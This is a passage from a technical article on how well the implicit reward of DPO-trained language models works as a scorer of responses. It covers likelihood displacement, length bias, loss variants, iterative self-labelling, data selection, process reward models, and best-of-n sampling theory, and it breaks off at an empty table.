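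A toy example shows how training can make an opposite answer more probable. The first coordinate of each vector measures agreement, and the second measures something unrelated, such as casualness. "No" has the vector (−1, 1), "Never" has (−2, 0) and "Yes" has (1, 1). The training direction is the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", which is (1, 1) because "No" is less negative and more casual than "Never". A step in that direction raises the raw score of "Yes" by 2 units, leaves that of "No" unchanged and lowers that of "Never" by 2. If "Yes" started out more probable than "Never", "No" loses probability.

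For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H^+$ is the sum of the hidden representations from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected response, then

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2 .$$

One experiment trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. On the UltraFeedback data, the chosen responses always lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in groups with low scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the losses. Pairs with a high CHES score often have a longer rejected response, so the score partly reflects length.

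Other explanations concern the loss itself. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that the loss's gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so the rejected response can dominate training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the gradients with respect to the two responses' log-probabilities have equal magnitude.

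Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises movement away from the reference model only on responses in the data. If an unseen response has at least as high a reward as any response in the data, the best policy for that objective gives every response in the data at most 37% of its reference probability. With $\beta=0.1$, their implicit rewards would then be at most −0.1. The DPO loss is compatible with this outcome, but the proof does not show that training will reach it.

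*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from other responses to the one the model is most confident in. The implicit reward would then favour that response whatever its quality. This is a particular risk in mathematics because few responses are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

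### Length and early tokens

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a small average change in log-probability can add up to a large score. With $\beta=0.1$, a response whose tokens have an average log-ratio of −0.02 scores −0.2 if it has 100 tokens and −0.8 if it has 400. The longer response scores much lower even though the average change per token is the same. If the average were +0.02, the longer response would score higher. Displacement makes the average change negative for many good responses, and greater length then lowers their scores further.

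Much of the summed implicit reward may have little to do with quality. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a separate reward model still agreed with 61.4% of human labels without the most frequent tokens, more than when it saw only those tokens. Yet the frequent tokens still contribute to the implicit reward. Token contributions also depend on when training stops. *Se-DPO* (2026) found limited overlap between the tokens with the largest implicit rewards early in training and those with the largest late in training.

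An explicit reward model does not add up scores across tokens. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the model's output was −4.87 at the first token of a summary and 0.65 at the last, and only the last value was used as the score. Such a model can still learn to prefer long responses, but its score does not automatically grow with length.

Because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, it also dilutes the effect of a good start. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, cut 1,000 pairs of UltraFeedback responses short at various points, had two language models complete them, and scored the results with a reward model. Even with short openings, completions of the chosen responses scored higher than completions of the rejected ones. Longer openings widened the gap, but by less and less.

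Suppose the first 20 tokens of a good response gain a total of 10 units of log-probability, which is worth a reward of 1.0. If the next 380 tokens lose an average of 0.03 units each, the reward falls by 1.14 to −0.14. A response that stopped after the same opening would have a reward of 1.0.

*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) tested the implicit reward on shortened responses. The reward's agreement with human labels improved as more of each response was included, but the paper concludes that the early tokens are enough to judge which response is better. That conclusion depends on the data, since the decisive error in a mathematical solution may be in the last line.

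### One cut-off for many prompts

The implicit reward leaves out the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which varies from prompt to prompt. *Direct Value Optimization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) derives this term as the value of the prompt before the model has written anything. This value is high when the reference model already tends to write good responses. Using a single implicit-reward cut-off for all prompts ignores the term, and the resulting error remains even if the policy is optimal.

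Each prompt in the table below has one response worth considering, and all other responses have a reward of 0. The implicit rewards are those of the optimal policy with $\beta=0.1$.

| Prompt | True reward of the response | Probability under the reference model | Missing term | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 50% | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| B | 1.0 | 1% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.5 | 1% | 0.09 | 0.41 |

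A cut-off of 0.2 would discard the excellent response to prompt A and keep the mediocre response to prompt C.

Prompt A also illustrates a hard limit. No probability can exceed 1, so

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)\le-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

A response with a reference probability of 0.5 can score at most $0.1\times\log 2$, or 0.069, however good it is, while a response with a reference log-probability of −100 could in principle score as high as 10.

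Only very short or formulaic responses have a 50% chance of being written word for word, but a similar limit applies to groups of responses. If half of what the reference model writes for a prompt is good, the policy can at most double the total probability of the good responses. Their average implicit reward, weighted by how often the reference model writes them, is therefore also at most 0.069, so good responses score low on average for prompts that the reference model already handles well.

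An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs has no such ceiling. However, its scores are not necessarily comparable across prompts either, because its loss is unaffected by the same kind of offset. It is safer to use both scorers to compare responses to the same prompt.

Another option is to estimate the missing term. Zhang and colleagues do this for mathematical reasoning with a tree search, which explores different ways to continue a solution and checks the final answers. They train the policy on the resulting values instead of on preference pairs. After three rounds, Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K rose from 74.6% to 80.6%. The search takes up to 80 iterations per problem and needs checkable answers. They did not test whether the estimates make a cut-off reliable.

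### How often good responses score low

Few studies directly measure how often good responses receive low implicit rewards. Displacement studies report average changes for chosen responses, and ranking studies report the share of pairs ordered correctly. Neither gives the share of high-quality responses that fall in, say, the lowest-scoring fifth. Chosen responses are also a poor substitute for high-quality ones, since a chosen response only has to be better than the response it was paired with.

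Reward accuracy can be used to roughly estimate how many good responses receive low implicit rewards. Suppose half of the responses are good and half bad, and each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width. A scorer that ranks 65% of good-bad pairs correctly would then put about 39% of the good responses in the lower-scoring half. At 75% accuracy, the figure would be about 32%. The true shares could be higher when responses come from many prompts, because the missing prompt-dependent term adds further errors. Measuring them would require rating the quality of each response on an absolute scale and comparing the ratings with the implicit rewards.

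### Changing the loss

Several variants of DPO address these faults. Most published tests measure how well the trained models write, so they give only indirect evidence about how well they score responses.

#### Length normalisation

The simplest correction is to divide a response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. The 100-token and 400-token responses above would then receive the same score, but this normalisation does not stop displacement.

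Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a length-normalised loss plus a term that supports the chosen response. Over 96% of the final margin came from lowering the rejected responses, while the chosen ones barely changed. Accuracy held steady on extracting details from financial filings but dropped by 30 points on sorting queries into five categories. Without a comparison run, it is unclear which part of the loss caused the drop. The margins also differed by a factor of up to 3.4 depending on whether Yuan calculated them with the compressed model used in training or the uncompressed one, which is another reason to distrust fixed cut-offs.

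*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) found mixed results for SimPO, which normalises for length and drops the reference model, in a controlled comparison with DPO. On GSM8K, SimPO scored 38.7% against DPO's 49.1% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but 85.8% against 83.9% with a 7-billion-parameter model. Li also tested 19 alternatives to DPO at the smaller size, including several designed to prevent displacement, and none was significantly better than DPO. With five runs each and a strict statistical threshold, the test could have missed moderate gains.

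Xiao and colleagues instead shorten the longer response in each training pair to the length of the shorter one. This removes the length difference and gives early tokens more weight. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, it raised the length-adjusted win rate of a DPO-trained Mistral 7B model from 12.9% to 24.7%. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same measure rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. The method works only if the chosen response is still better after the cut, so it doesn't suit tasks where the ending determines which response is better.

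#### Supporting the chosen response

Adding a likelihood term to the loss directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big].$$

In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, a term of this kind prevented the drop in refusal rates. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates further, but this meant discarding most of the data.

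Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult. Cho and colleagues note that with the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the added term pushes up the chosen response's probability at least ten times as hard as the DPO loss does. In their training runs, it drove the probabilities of chosen responses towards 1 and moved the policy far from the reference model. This could create a new scoring error, with responses that resemble the training examples scoring highly because the model has memorised those examples.

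DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty only when the chosen response's implicit reward is below zero. This targets displacement more precisely, but Cho and colleagues found that unseen responses still gained probability under DPOP in a small artificial task.

#### Limiting the rejected response

Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can gain from lowering the rejected response. It replaces that response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

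$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^-\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x).$$

The mixture never falls below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)$, so if the loss on a pair keeps decreasing, the chosen response must keep at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, its implicit reward could not drop below −0.069, so the good response in the three-response example could not have reached −1.0. This guarantee assumes training on a single pair, and when a model trains on thousands, the loss on some of them can rise.

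The table shows the results with Qwen2.5 models on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and on GSM8K.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO is ahead throughout, but by small margins, and each result comes from a single run.

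Pipano and colleagues instead increase the penalty when a response loses probability. Their method, SquaredPO, replaces the implicit reward $\beta\log t$ with $\beta(\log t)/t$, where $t$ is the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to that under the reference model. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 4.21% kept falling under SquaredPO, compared with 99.63% under DPO. After four epochs, GPT-4 preferred SquaredPO's summaries to those of the original model 51.0% of the time, compared with 34.7% for DPO. DPO was slightly ahead after one epoch, which is where many developers usually stop.

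SquaredPO's reward is awkward to use as a scorer, though, because $(\log t)/t$ peaks when a response has become about 2.7 times as probable and then declines towards zero. A response that has become ten times as probable would score lower than one that has become three times as probable, so a strongly favoured response could again receive a low score.

#### Learning from an explicit reward model

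Fisch and colleagues train the policy to reproduce an explicit reward model's margins, an approach known as distillation. For any two responses to a prompt, the loss is

$$\Big(\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]-\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2 .$$

The target margin is finite, so the loss does not reward pushing the rejected response towards zero probability. The pairs need no labels, so they can include responses that the original data lacked. In the three-response example, if the explicit model also puts the good response 3 points above the bad one, the faulty policy already has zero loss on that pair. Only pairs that include the mediocre response would correct that response's score.

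An optional penalty, proportional to $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, helps more broadly. The divergence equals $-1/\beta$ times the average implicit reward of the reference model's responses, so the penalty directly discourages low implicit rewards for the kind of text the model used to write.

To test the approach, Fisch and colleagues built training sets of Reddit summaries, varying the share of pairs in which the longer summary was preferred from 20% to 80%. Distillation, particularly with the penalty, clearly outperformed DPO when the data were biased by length and performed similarly when they were not. It requires training a reward model and scoring every pair once, which takes much less computation than generating new text throughout training. But a developer who only needs a scorer could skip distillation and use the explicit reward model directly.

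## Tasks in which the implicit reward is used as the scorer

A developer who has trained a model with DPO can compute its implicit reward without new labels or further training, which is the best argument for using it. The implicit reward also scores every token, whereas an ordinary explicit reward model is trained to score only complete responses.

Researchers have used the implicit reward to label new preference pairs, choose which existing pairs to train on, and score the steps of a solution.

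### Labelling new preference pairs

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen and colleagues use a DPO model's implicit reward to train the same model further. Their method, DICE, is a form of iterative DPO. In each round, the current policy generates 16 responses to each of a set of prompts from the original preference data. The implicit reward scores the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for each prompt form a new pair. DPO then trains the policy on the new pairs mixed with some of the original ones, using the current policy as the reference model.

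The score is the implicit reward minus a length penalty, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of characters in the response. Without the penalty, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. An automatic search found that $\alpha=0.023$ almost removed the difference. The best share of original pairs was 50% for one model and 10% for the other.

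The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Before DICE | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-DPO | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |

When Chen and colleagues instead prompted each model to grade its own responses, the best results were 15.4% and 21.8%. They tuned DICE on AlpacaEval 2, but the gains carried over to Arena-Hard, where the Llama model's score rose from 22.3% to 39.1% in two rounds.

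It may seem odd that a model can improve by learning from its own scores. The formula for the optimal policy suggests part of the answer. If the new labels followed the implicit reward exactly, with no length deduction and the same $\beta$, the best policy after another round would be

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

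The new round would repeat the shift that the first DPO training made, as if the developer had halved $\beta$ from the start. That can help if the first training kept the model too close to the reference model, but it adds no information about what people prefer, and repeating it eventually moves the model too far away. The fall in round 3 fits this explanation.

The length deduction adds information and produced most of the length-adjusted gain. With Zephyr and no original data, one round of training reached 13.3% without the deduction and 18.9% with it. Doubling the deduction lowered the result to 14.4%. Chen and colleagues also credit training on the model's own responses, which can correct bad responses that the original pairs never covered.

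GPT-4o labelled 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses, and the implicit reward agreed with its labels on 69.8% of them. An explicit reward model trained from the same starting model on the same data agreed on 62.4%, and another trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6%.

This comparison is biased towards the implicit reward because the pairs came from DICE's first-round dataset, which consists of the responses that the implicit reward, after the length deduction, had scored furthest apart. Any scorer looks better on the pairs it scores furthest apart, so a fair test would use random pairs. Chen and colleagues also did not run DICE with the explicit model's labels. When Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment, explicit labels produced the better policy.

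### Choosing which pairs to train on

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use the implicit reward to shrink a preference dataset. They take an existing DPO model and its reference model, compute the reward margin between the chosen and rejected responses in every pair, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. They then train a different model on those pairs.

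The reasoning is that the DPO gradient gives more weight to pairs with small margins (0.5 at a margin of 0, compared with 0.05 at a margin of 3), so the model should learn more from them.

The argument fits the method only loosely. The weight depends on the margin under the model being trained, which is zero for every pair when DPO starts. Qi and colleagues also sort by the signed margin, so the pairs that the selecting model ranks wrongly come first. If it ranks more than 10% of pairs wrongly, which is likely, the selected tenth contains only such pairs. Qi and colleagues describe the selected pairs as borderline, but many must have margins well below zero.

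The results are still good. The table shows the overall RewardBench accuracy of explicit reward models trained on each subset, and the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of policies trained on the same subset with DPO. Each cell gives the results for the selected 10%, a random 10% and the full dataset, in that order.

| Dataset | Reward model accuracy | Policy win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% / 68.8% / 70.1% | 17.9% / 16.6% / 17.8% |
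| Skywork | 75.9% / 71.9% / 78.1% | 20.6% / 19.6% / 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% / 70.2% / 73.9% | 18.4% / 17.5% / 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% / 73.9% / 75.6% | 19.9% / 18.6% / 18.7% |

The selected pairs beat the random ones in all eight comparisons. Compared with the full dataset, they worked better for training policies than for training reward models. On Skywork, training on even a random tenth of the data produced a better policy than training on all of it, so selection explains only part of that gain. The reward models also lost accuracy on reasoning with every dataset, falling from 83.5% to 61.4% on Skywork.

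Selecting pairs and training on them took 83 minutes on Skywork, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full data. Selecting with Gemma or Tülu models instead of Llama gave nearly the same reward model accuracy. Choosing the longest pairs gave 73.0%, so length does not explain the whole effect.

The success of Qi and colleagues' method is in tension with *FocalPO*, which improved on DPO by giving less weight to wrongly ranked pairs. But *FocalPO* judges pairs using the model being trained, while Qi and colleagues use a finished model, so the two methods may pick out different pairs.

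#### Does the implicit reward avoid distribution shift?

Qi and colleagues write that explicit reward models suffer from distribution shift, whereas the implicit reward stays aligned with the policy throughout training. It stays aligned only in the sense that it changes whenever the policy does. The changed reward may still be inaccurate on new responses, because standard DPO never collects labels for them. When Lin and colleagues tested both kinds of scorer on unfamiliar data, the implicit reward lost more accuracy than the explicit models did.

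The claimed advantage would not apply to this method anyway, because the model that computes the margins, like an explicit reward model, is frozen and usually different from the model being trained.

Data selection also avoids much of the problem, because every pair already has a label. The implicit reward only has to find useful pairs, not identify the better response in each one, and ranking a pair wrongly can help show that the pair is useful.

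### Scoring the steps of a solution

A mathematical solution can have a single wrong step, so a process reward model scores each step as well as the whole solution. Training an explicit one usually requires a label for every step. Math-Shepherd produces these labels by having a language model complete the solution several times from each step and checking how often the final answer is correct. At eight completions per step, a ten-step solution requires 80 completions.

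The implicit reward offers a cheaper route because it is already a sum over tokens:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}.$$

Adding the terms that belong to one step gives that step's score. With $\beta=0.05$, a step whose log-ratios add up to −6 scores −0.3.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, show what the running total means. If $q_t$ is the sum of the first $t$ terms, then

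$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\Big].$$

The average is over the reference model's possible completions of the partial solution. The equation holds because $e^{\hat r_\theta/\beta}$ is the probability ratio for the first $t$ tokens times the ratio for the rest, and the second ratio averages 1 over these completions, just as the ratio for whole responses averages 1 over the reference model's responses.

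The score of a partial solution is therefore an average of its completions' scores, weighted towards the highest. If one completion in ten scores 0.2 and the rest score 0, the ordinary average is 0.02, but $q_t$ at $\beta=0.05$ is about 0.09.

The equation holds for any two language models, however badly trained, so it is not evidence that the scores track correctness. Whether they do depends on how the models were trained.

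#### Training on checked answers

Yuan and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems and labelled each solution by its final answer. One version of their scorer applies the ordinary DPO loss to pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution. Another trains on single solutions with the cross-entropy loss, where $l$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one:

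$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}=-\,\mathbb E\Big[l\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)+(1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y))\big)\Big].$$

Both versions label solutions by checking the answer instead of using a judge's preference, so disagreement between judges no longer limits accuracy. The labels can still mislead about individual steps, because a flawed solution sometimes reaches the right answer.

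The cross-entropy version departs further from DPO. It can learn from problems whose sampled solutions are all correct or all incorrect, which supply no preference pairs. Its loss also depends on each score, not just on the margin between the two. In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, the good response scored −1 and the bad one −4, so the DPO loss was only 0.05. Cross-entropy would give the good response alone a loss of 1.31, which pushes its probability back up.

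The ceiling on implicit rewards means that $\sigma(\hat r_\theta)$ can't be read as the probability that a solution is correct. With $\beta=0.05$ and a problem that the reference model solves half the time, correct solutions have an average implicit reward of at most 0.035, and $\sigma(0.035)$ is about 51%.

#### Best-of-n results against explicit step scorers

To choose among several solutions, Yuan and colleagues judged each one by its lowest-scoring step. The table shows accuracy on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The first three results columns, one for each of three models, are for the solution chosen from 64, and the last averages the results for choosing from 4, 16 and 64 solutions.

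| Scorer | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single solution) | 9.6% | 44.6% | 63.2% | 39.1% |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B, probabilities only | 18.4% | 52.2% | 71.0% | 45.8% |
| Implicit, DPO | 28.8% | 57.0% | 72.2% | 50.4% |
| Implicit, cross-entropy | 28.0% | 53.0% | 67.2% | 48.4% |
| Math-Shepherd, same training problems | 26.8% | 52.8% | 68.8% | 47.8% |
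| RLHFlow, Mistral data | 30.2% | 50.6% | 71.2% | 49.1% |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | 25.2% | 55.8% | 73.0% | 49.1% |

The comparison with Math-Shepherd is the fairest, because Yuan and colleagues trained it themselves on the same data. The DPO version leads it by 2.6 points on average, and the cross-entropy version by 0.6. With 500 problems, chance can move a single figure by about two points, so the safer conclusion is that the implicit scorers were at least as good. They also needed much less computation. Data collection and training for Math-Shepherd took about 39 times as much as for the cross-entropy version.

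Much of the ability to recognise a good solution was evidently already in the starting model. In the second row, Llama 3.1 8B's raw probabilities, with no scorer training and no reference model, gave 6.7 of the 11.3 points that the DPO version gained over a single solution. Removing the reference model from the trained scorer also did little harm, whereas on RM-Bench it lowered DPO models' scores by 6 to 14 points. Majority voting, which needs no scorer and returns the most common final answer, also beat the cross-entropy version, though combining the two worked better than either.

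The "free" in the paper's title refers to the step labels. The scorer itself still needs training, and it is poor at solving problems. Training lowered the DPO version's accuracy at solving MATH problems from 45.2% to 25.8%. A version trained with another loss, KTO, was the worst of the implicit scorers at scoring answers, but the only one whose problem-solving accuracy rose, to 46.6%. This supports Razin and colleagues' argument that a model can learn to score answers without learning to write them.

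#### PRIME

PRIME, the successor to this work, uses the token scores during reinforcement learning. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui (2025) explains that step labels cost too much to keep collecting as the policy changes, and that a fixed step scorer becomes easy to exploit. PRIME therefore updates the scorer throughout training, using only checks of final answers.

In each round of PRIME, the policy writes several solutions per problem, a checker marks the answers, and the marks are used to update the implicit scorer. The policy is then trained on both the token scores and the marks. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME compares each solution's rewards with those of other solutions to the same problem, so a solution gains only if it does better than the others.

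PRIME, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, improved on the fine-tuned model by an average of 15.1% across several reasoning benchmarks. The resulting model beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks using a tenth as much training data. But reinforcement learning on checked answers improves models even without token scores, so these figures do not isolate the scorer's contribution.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, provide a better comparison. They trained four small models with PRIME and, separately, with GRPO, a standard method that here used only the final-answer reward. The token scores made little difference. PRIME had higher average accuracy than GRPO with two Qwen models (15.2% against 14.5%, and 34.4% against 33.5%) and lower with two Llama models (3.9% against 4.2%, and 9.2% against 9.8%).

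PRIME also requires answers that are either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the idea to agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task. It applies a DPO-style loss to pairs of complete attempts and derives a score for each action.

#### Finding the wrong step

Best-of-$n$ tests whether a scorer can pick a good solution, which it might do without being able to locate the errors in bad ones. Gao and colleagues tested both abilities. They trained every scorer on solutions from the same fine-tuned policy, then used it to choose among new solutions from that policy and to locate errors in ProcessBench, a set of solutions in a different format. Each cell of the table lists results for Q-RM, an explicit scorer, and for implicit scorers trained by DPO and by cross-entropy, in that order.

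| Base model | Best-of-n accuracy | ProcessBench F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.1 / 26.3 / 25.1 | 38.2 / 27.8 / 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.3 / 46.7 / 46.7 | 45.3 / 42.4 / 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.3 / 7.7 / 8.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 / 27.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.7 / 19.9 / 20.3 | 37.7 / 31.9 / 30.0 |

The three scorers perform similarly on best-of-$n$. On ProcessBench, the explicit scorer scores 3 to 13 points higher with three of the four models. An explicit scorer also did better in an earlier comparison. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a ProcessBench score of 53.0% for its own explicit scorer and 31.3% for EurusPRM, an implicit scorer from the group behind PRIME. Both train without step labels.

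Gao and colleagues blame a mismatch between training and use. The loss constrains only the total score of a finished solution. A total of 0.6 could come from three steps worth 0.2 each, or from steps worth 0.9, −0.5 and 0.2, and the loss would be the same. Yuan and colleagues' equation does not prevent this, because it relates a partial solution's score to the scores of all its possible completions, and training covers only a few of those.

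IPVRM, the proposed remedy, keeps the log-ratio but trains its running total at every token, divided by the number of tokens so far, to predict whether the solution ends correctly. It scored 39.1, 45.6, 34.0 and 38.3 on ProcessBench with four models, slightly above the explicit scorer with three of them and well above it with Llama-3.2-1B. The weakness therefore seems to come more from the training method than from the log-ratio itself.

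Scores for single tokens are still doubtful. Gao and colleagues took 2,500 possible next tokens in partly written solutions and had the policy finish the solution once from each. The change in IPVRM's score at the token had a correlation of only 0.02 with whether the finished solution was correct. One completion is a noisy test, but if the scores predict correctness this weakly, having one for every token is less useful than it sounds.

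Formatting also causes problems for the implicit scorer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gave the other step scorers solutions with a blank line marking the end of each step. It had to omit these markers for the implicit scorer, because the extra tokens would have changed the probabilities that make up its score.

### Conditions that the successes share

The clearest condition these tasks share is that the scored text resembles the scorer's training data. DICE scores responses to prompts from the original preference data, and Yuan and colleagues' scorer rates the kind of mathematical solution it was trained on. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the implicit scorers performed about as well as the explicit one on familiar solutions but mostly did worse when the format changed.

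It probably helps if the same model writes both the scorer's training responses and the responses it scores, but this is not necessary. Yuan and colleagues trained their scorer only on solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, yet it also improved the choice among solutions by Mistral 7B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

Checkable answers make labels easy to produce and consistent, but DPO can still make a model worse. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained ten models to turn questions into database queries and checked each query by running it. DPO made six of the models worse when the responses contained only the query, but improved all ten when the responses also contained written reasoning. With the reasoning included, the implicit reward also became better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones.

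## Choosing one of several samples with an explicit scorer

Best-of-$n$ sampling works with any scorer. Several of the experiments above used it with the implicit reward, to test that reward, and the main alternative is an explicit scorer. In most of the earlier matched comparisons, explicit reward models ranked unfamiliar responses more accurately than implicit rewards did. Explicit scorers also include tools with no counterpart in DPO, such as a program that runs code to see whether it works.

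The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw $n$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a prompt $x$ from the policy, independently of each other.
2. Compute a score $s(x,y_i)$ for each response.
3. Return the response with the highest score, choosing at random if several tie.

The policy's parameters never change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the reward model's role as reranking and notes that a developer can add the method to almost any language model without further training. The drawback is that the policy must generate $n$ responses for each one a user sees.

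### With a perfect scorer

Suppose that the scorer always ranks responses correctly and that no two responses tie. To see how much selection helps, compare the selected response with one fresh sample from the same policy. That makes $n+1$ independent samples, each equally likely to be the best. The fresh sample is the best with probability $1/(n+1)$, so the selected response beats it with probability

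$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Selection also changes how often each response appears. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than response $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-$n$ returns $y$ when all $n$ samples score no higher than $y$ and at least one of them is $y$ itself. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write the resulting distribution as

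$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n.$$

For example, a response from the top 1% of the policy's outputs appears 1% of the time with one sample and about 15% of the time with best-of-16.

To find the KL divergence between this new distribution and the original policy, give each response a percentile $u$, the share of samples that score below it. If every individual response is very improbable, the percentile of a single sample is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that of the best of $n$ samples has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is then

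$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as the exact divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling, is only an upper bound. They also proved that $n/(n+1)$ is an upper bound on the win rate. In their example, a model gives a good answer half the time and a bad answer half the time. As $n$ grows, best-of-$n$ almost always returns the good answer, so the true divergence levels off at $\log 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing. The win rate levels off at 75%, counting ties as half, because half of the fresh samples are the same good answer and tie with it.

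The formula is accurate for long responses. At $n=16$, its error is at most 480 times the probability of the most likely response, which is negligible unless the policy tends to give the same response word for word. The table gives both quantities, with the divergence in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

| $n$ | Win rate against one fresh sample | KL divergence (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
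| 1 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 32 | 97.0% | 2.50 |

The second sample adds 16.7 percentage points to the win rate. Going from 16 samples to 32 adds only 2.9 points, yet it moves the output another 0.66 nats from the original policy. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) therefore treats the choice of $n$ as a trade-off between a higher expected reward and having to generate more text.

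Best-of-$n$ achieves close to the highest win rate possible for its divergence from the original policy. At a divergence of 1.84 nats, the highest possible win rate is 94.13%, and best-of-16 reaches 94.12%. The optimal policy at that divergence has the same exponential form as $\pi^*$ in the derivation of DPO, with each response's percentile as its reward. Beirami and colleagues cite a later proof that best-of-$n$ approaches the optimal trade-off between reward and divergence.

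When every response is either right or wrong, ties are common and the win rate is less informative. What matters then is whether at least one sample is right. If each sample is right with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two examples with a perfect scorer. Choosing among 10 samples raises the success rate from 30% to 97%, and choosing among 50 raises it from 10% to 99.5%.

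These figures apply to a single problem, and gains on a whole benchmark are usually smaller because $p$ varies across problems. Suppose a model solves half of the problems 60% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average accuracy is 30%, but 10 samples and a perfect scorer would raise it only to 50%.

### What each scorer takes in and puts out

Real scorers differ in how many responses they see at once and in what they return.

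| Scorer | Input | Output | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
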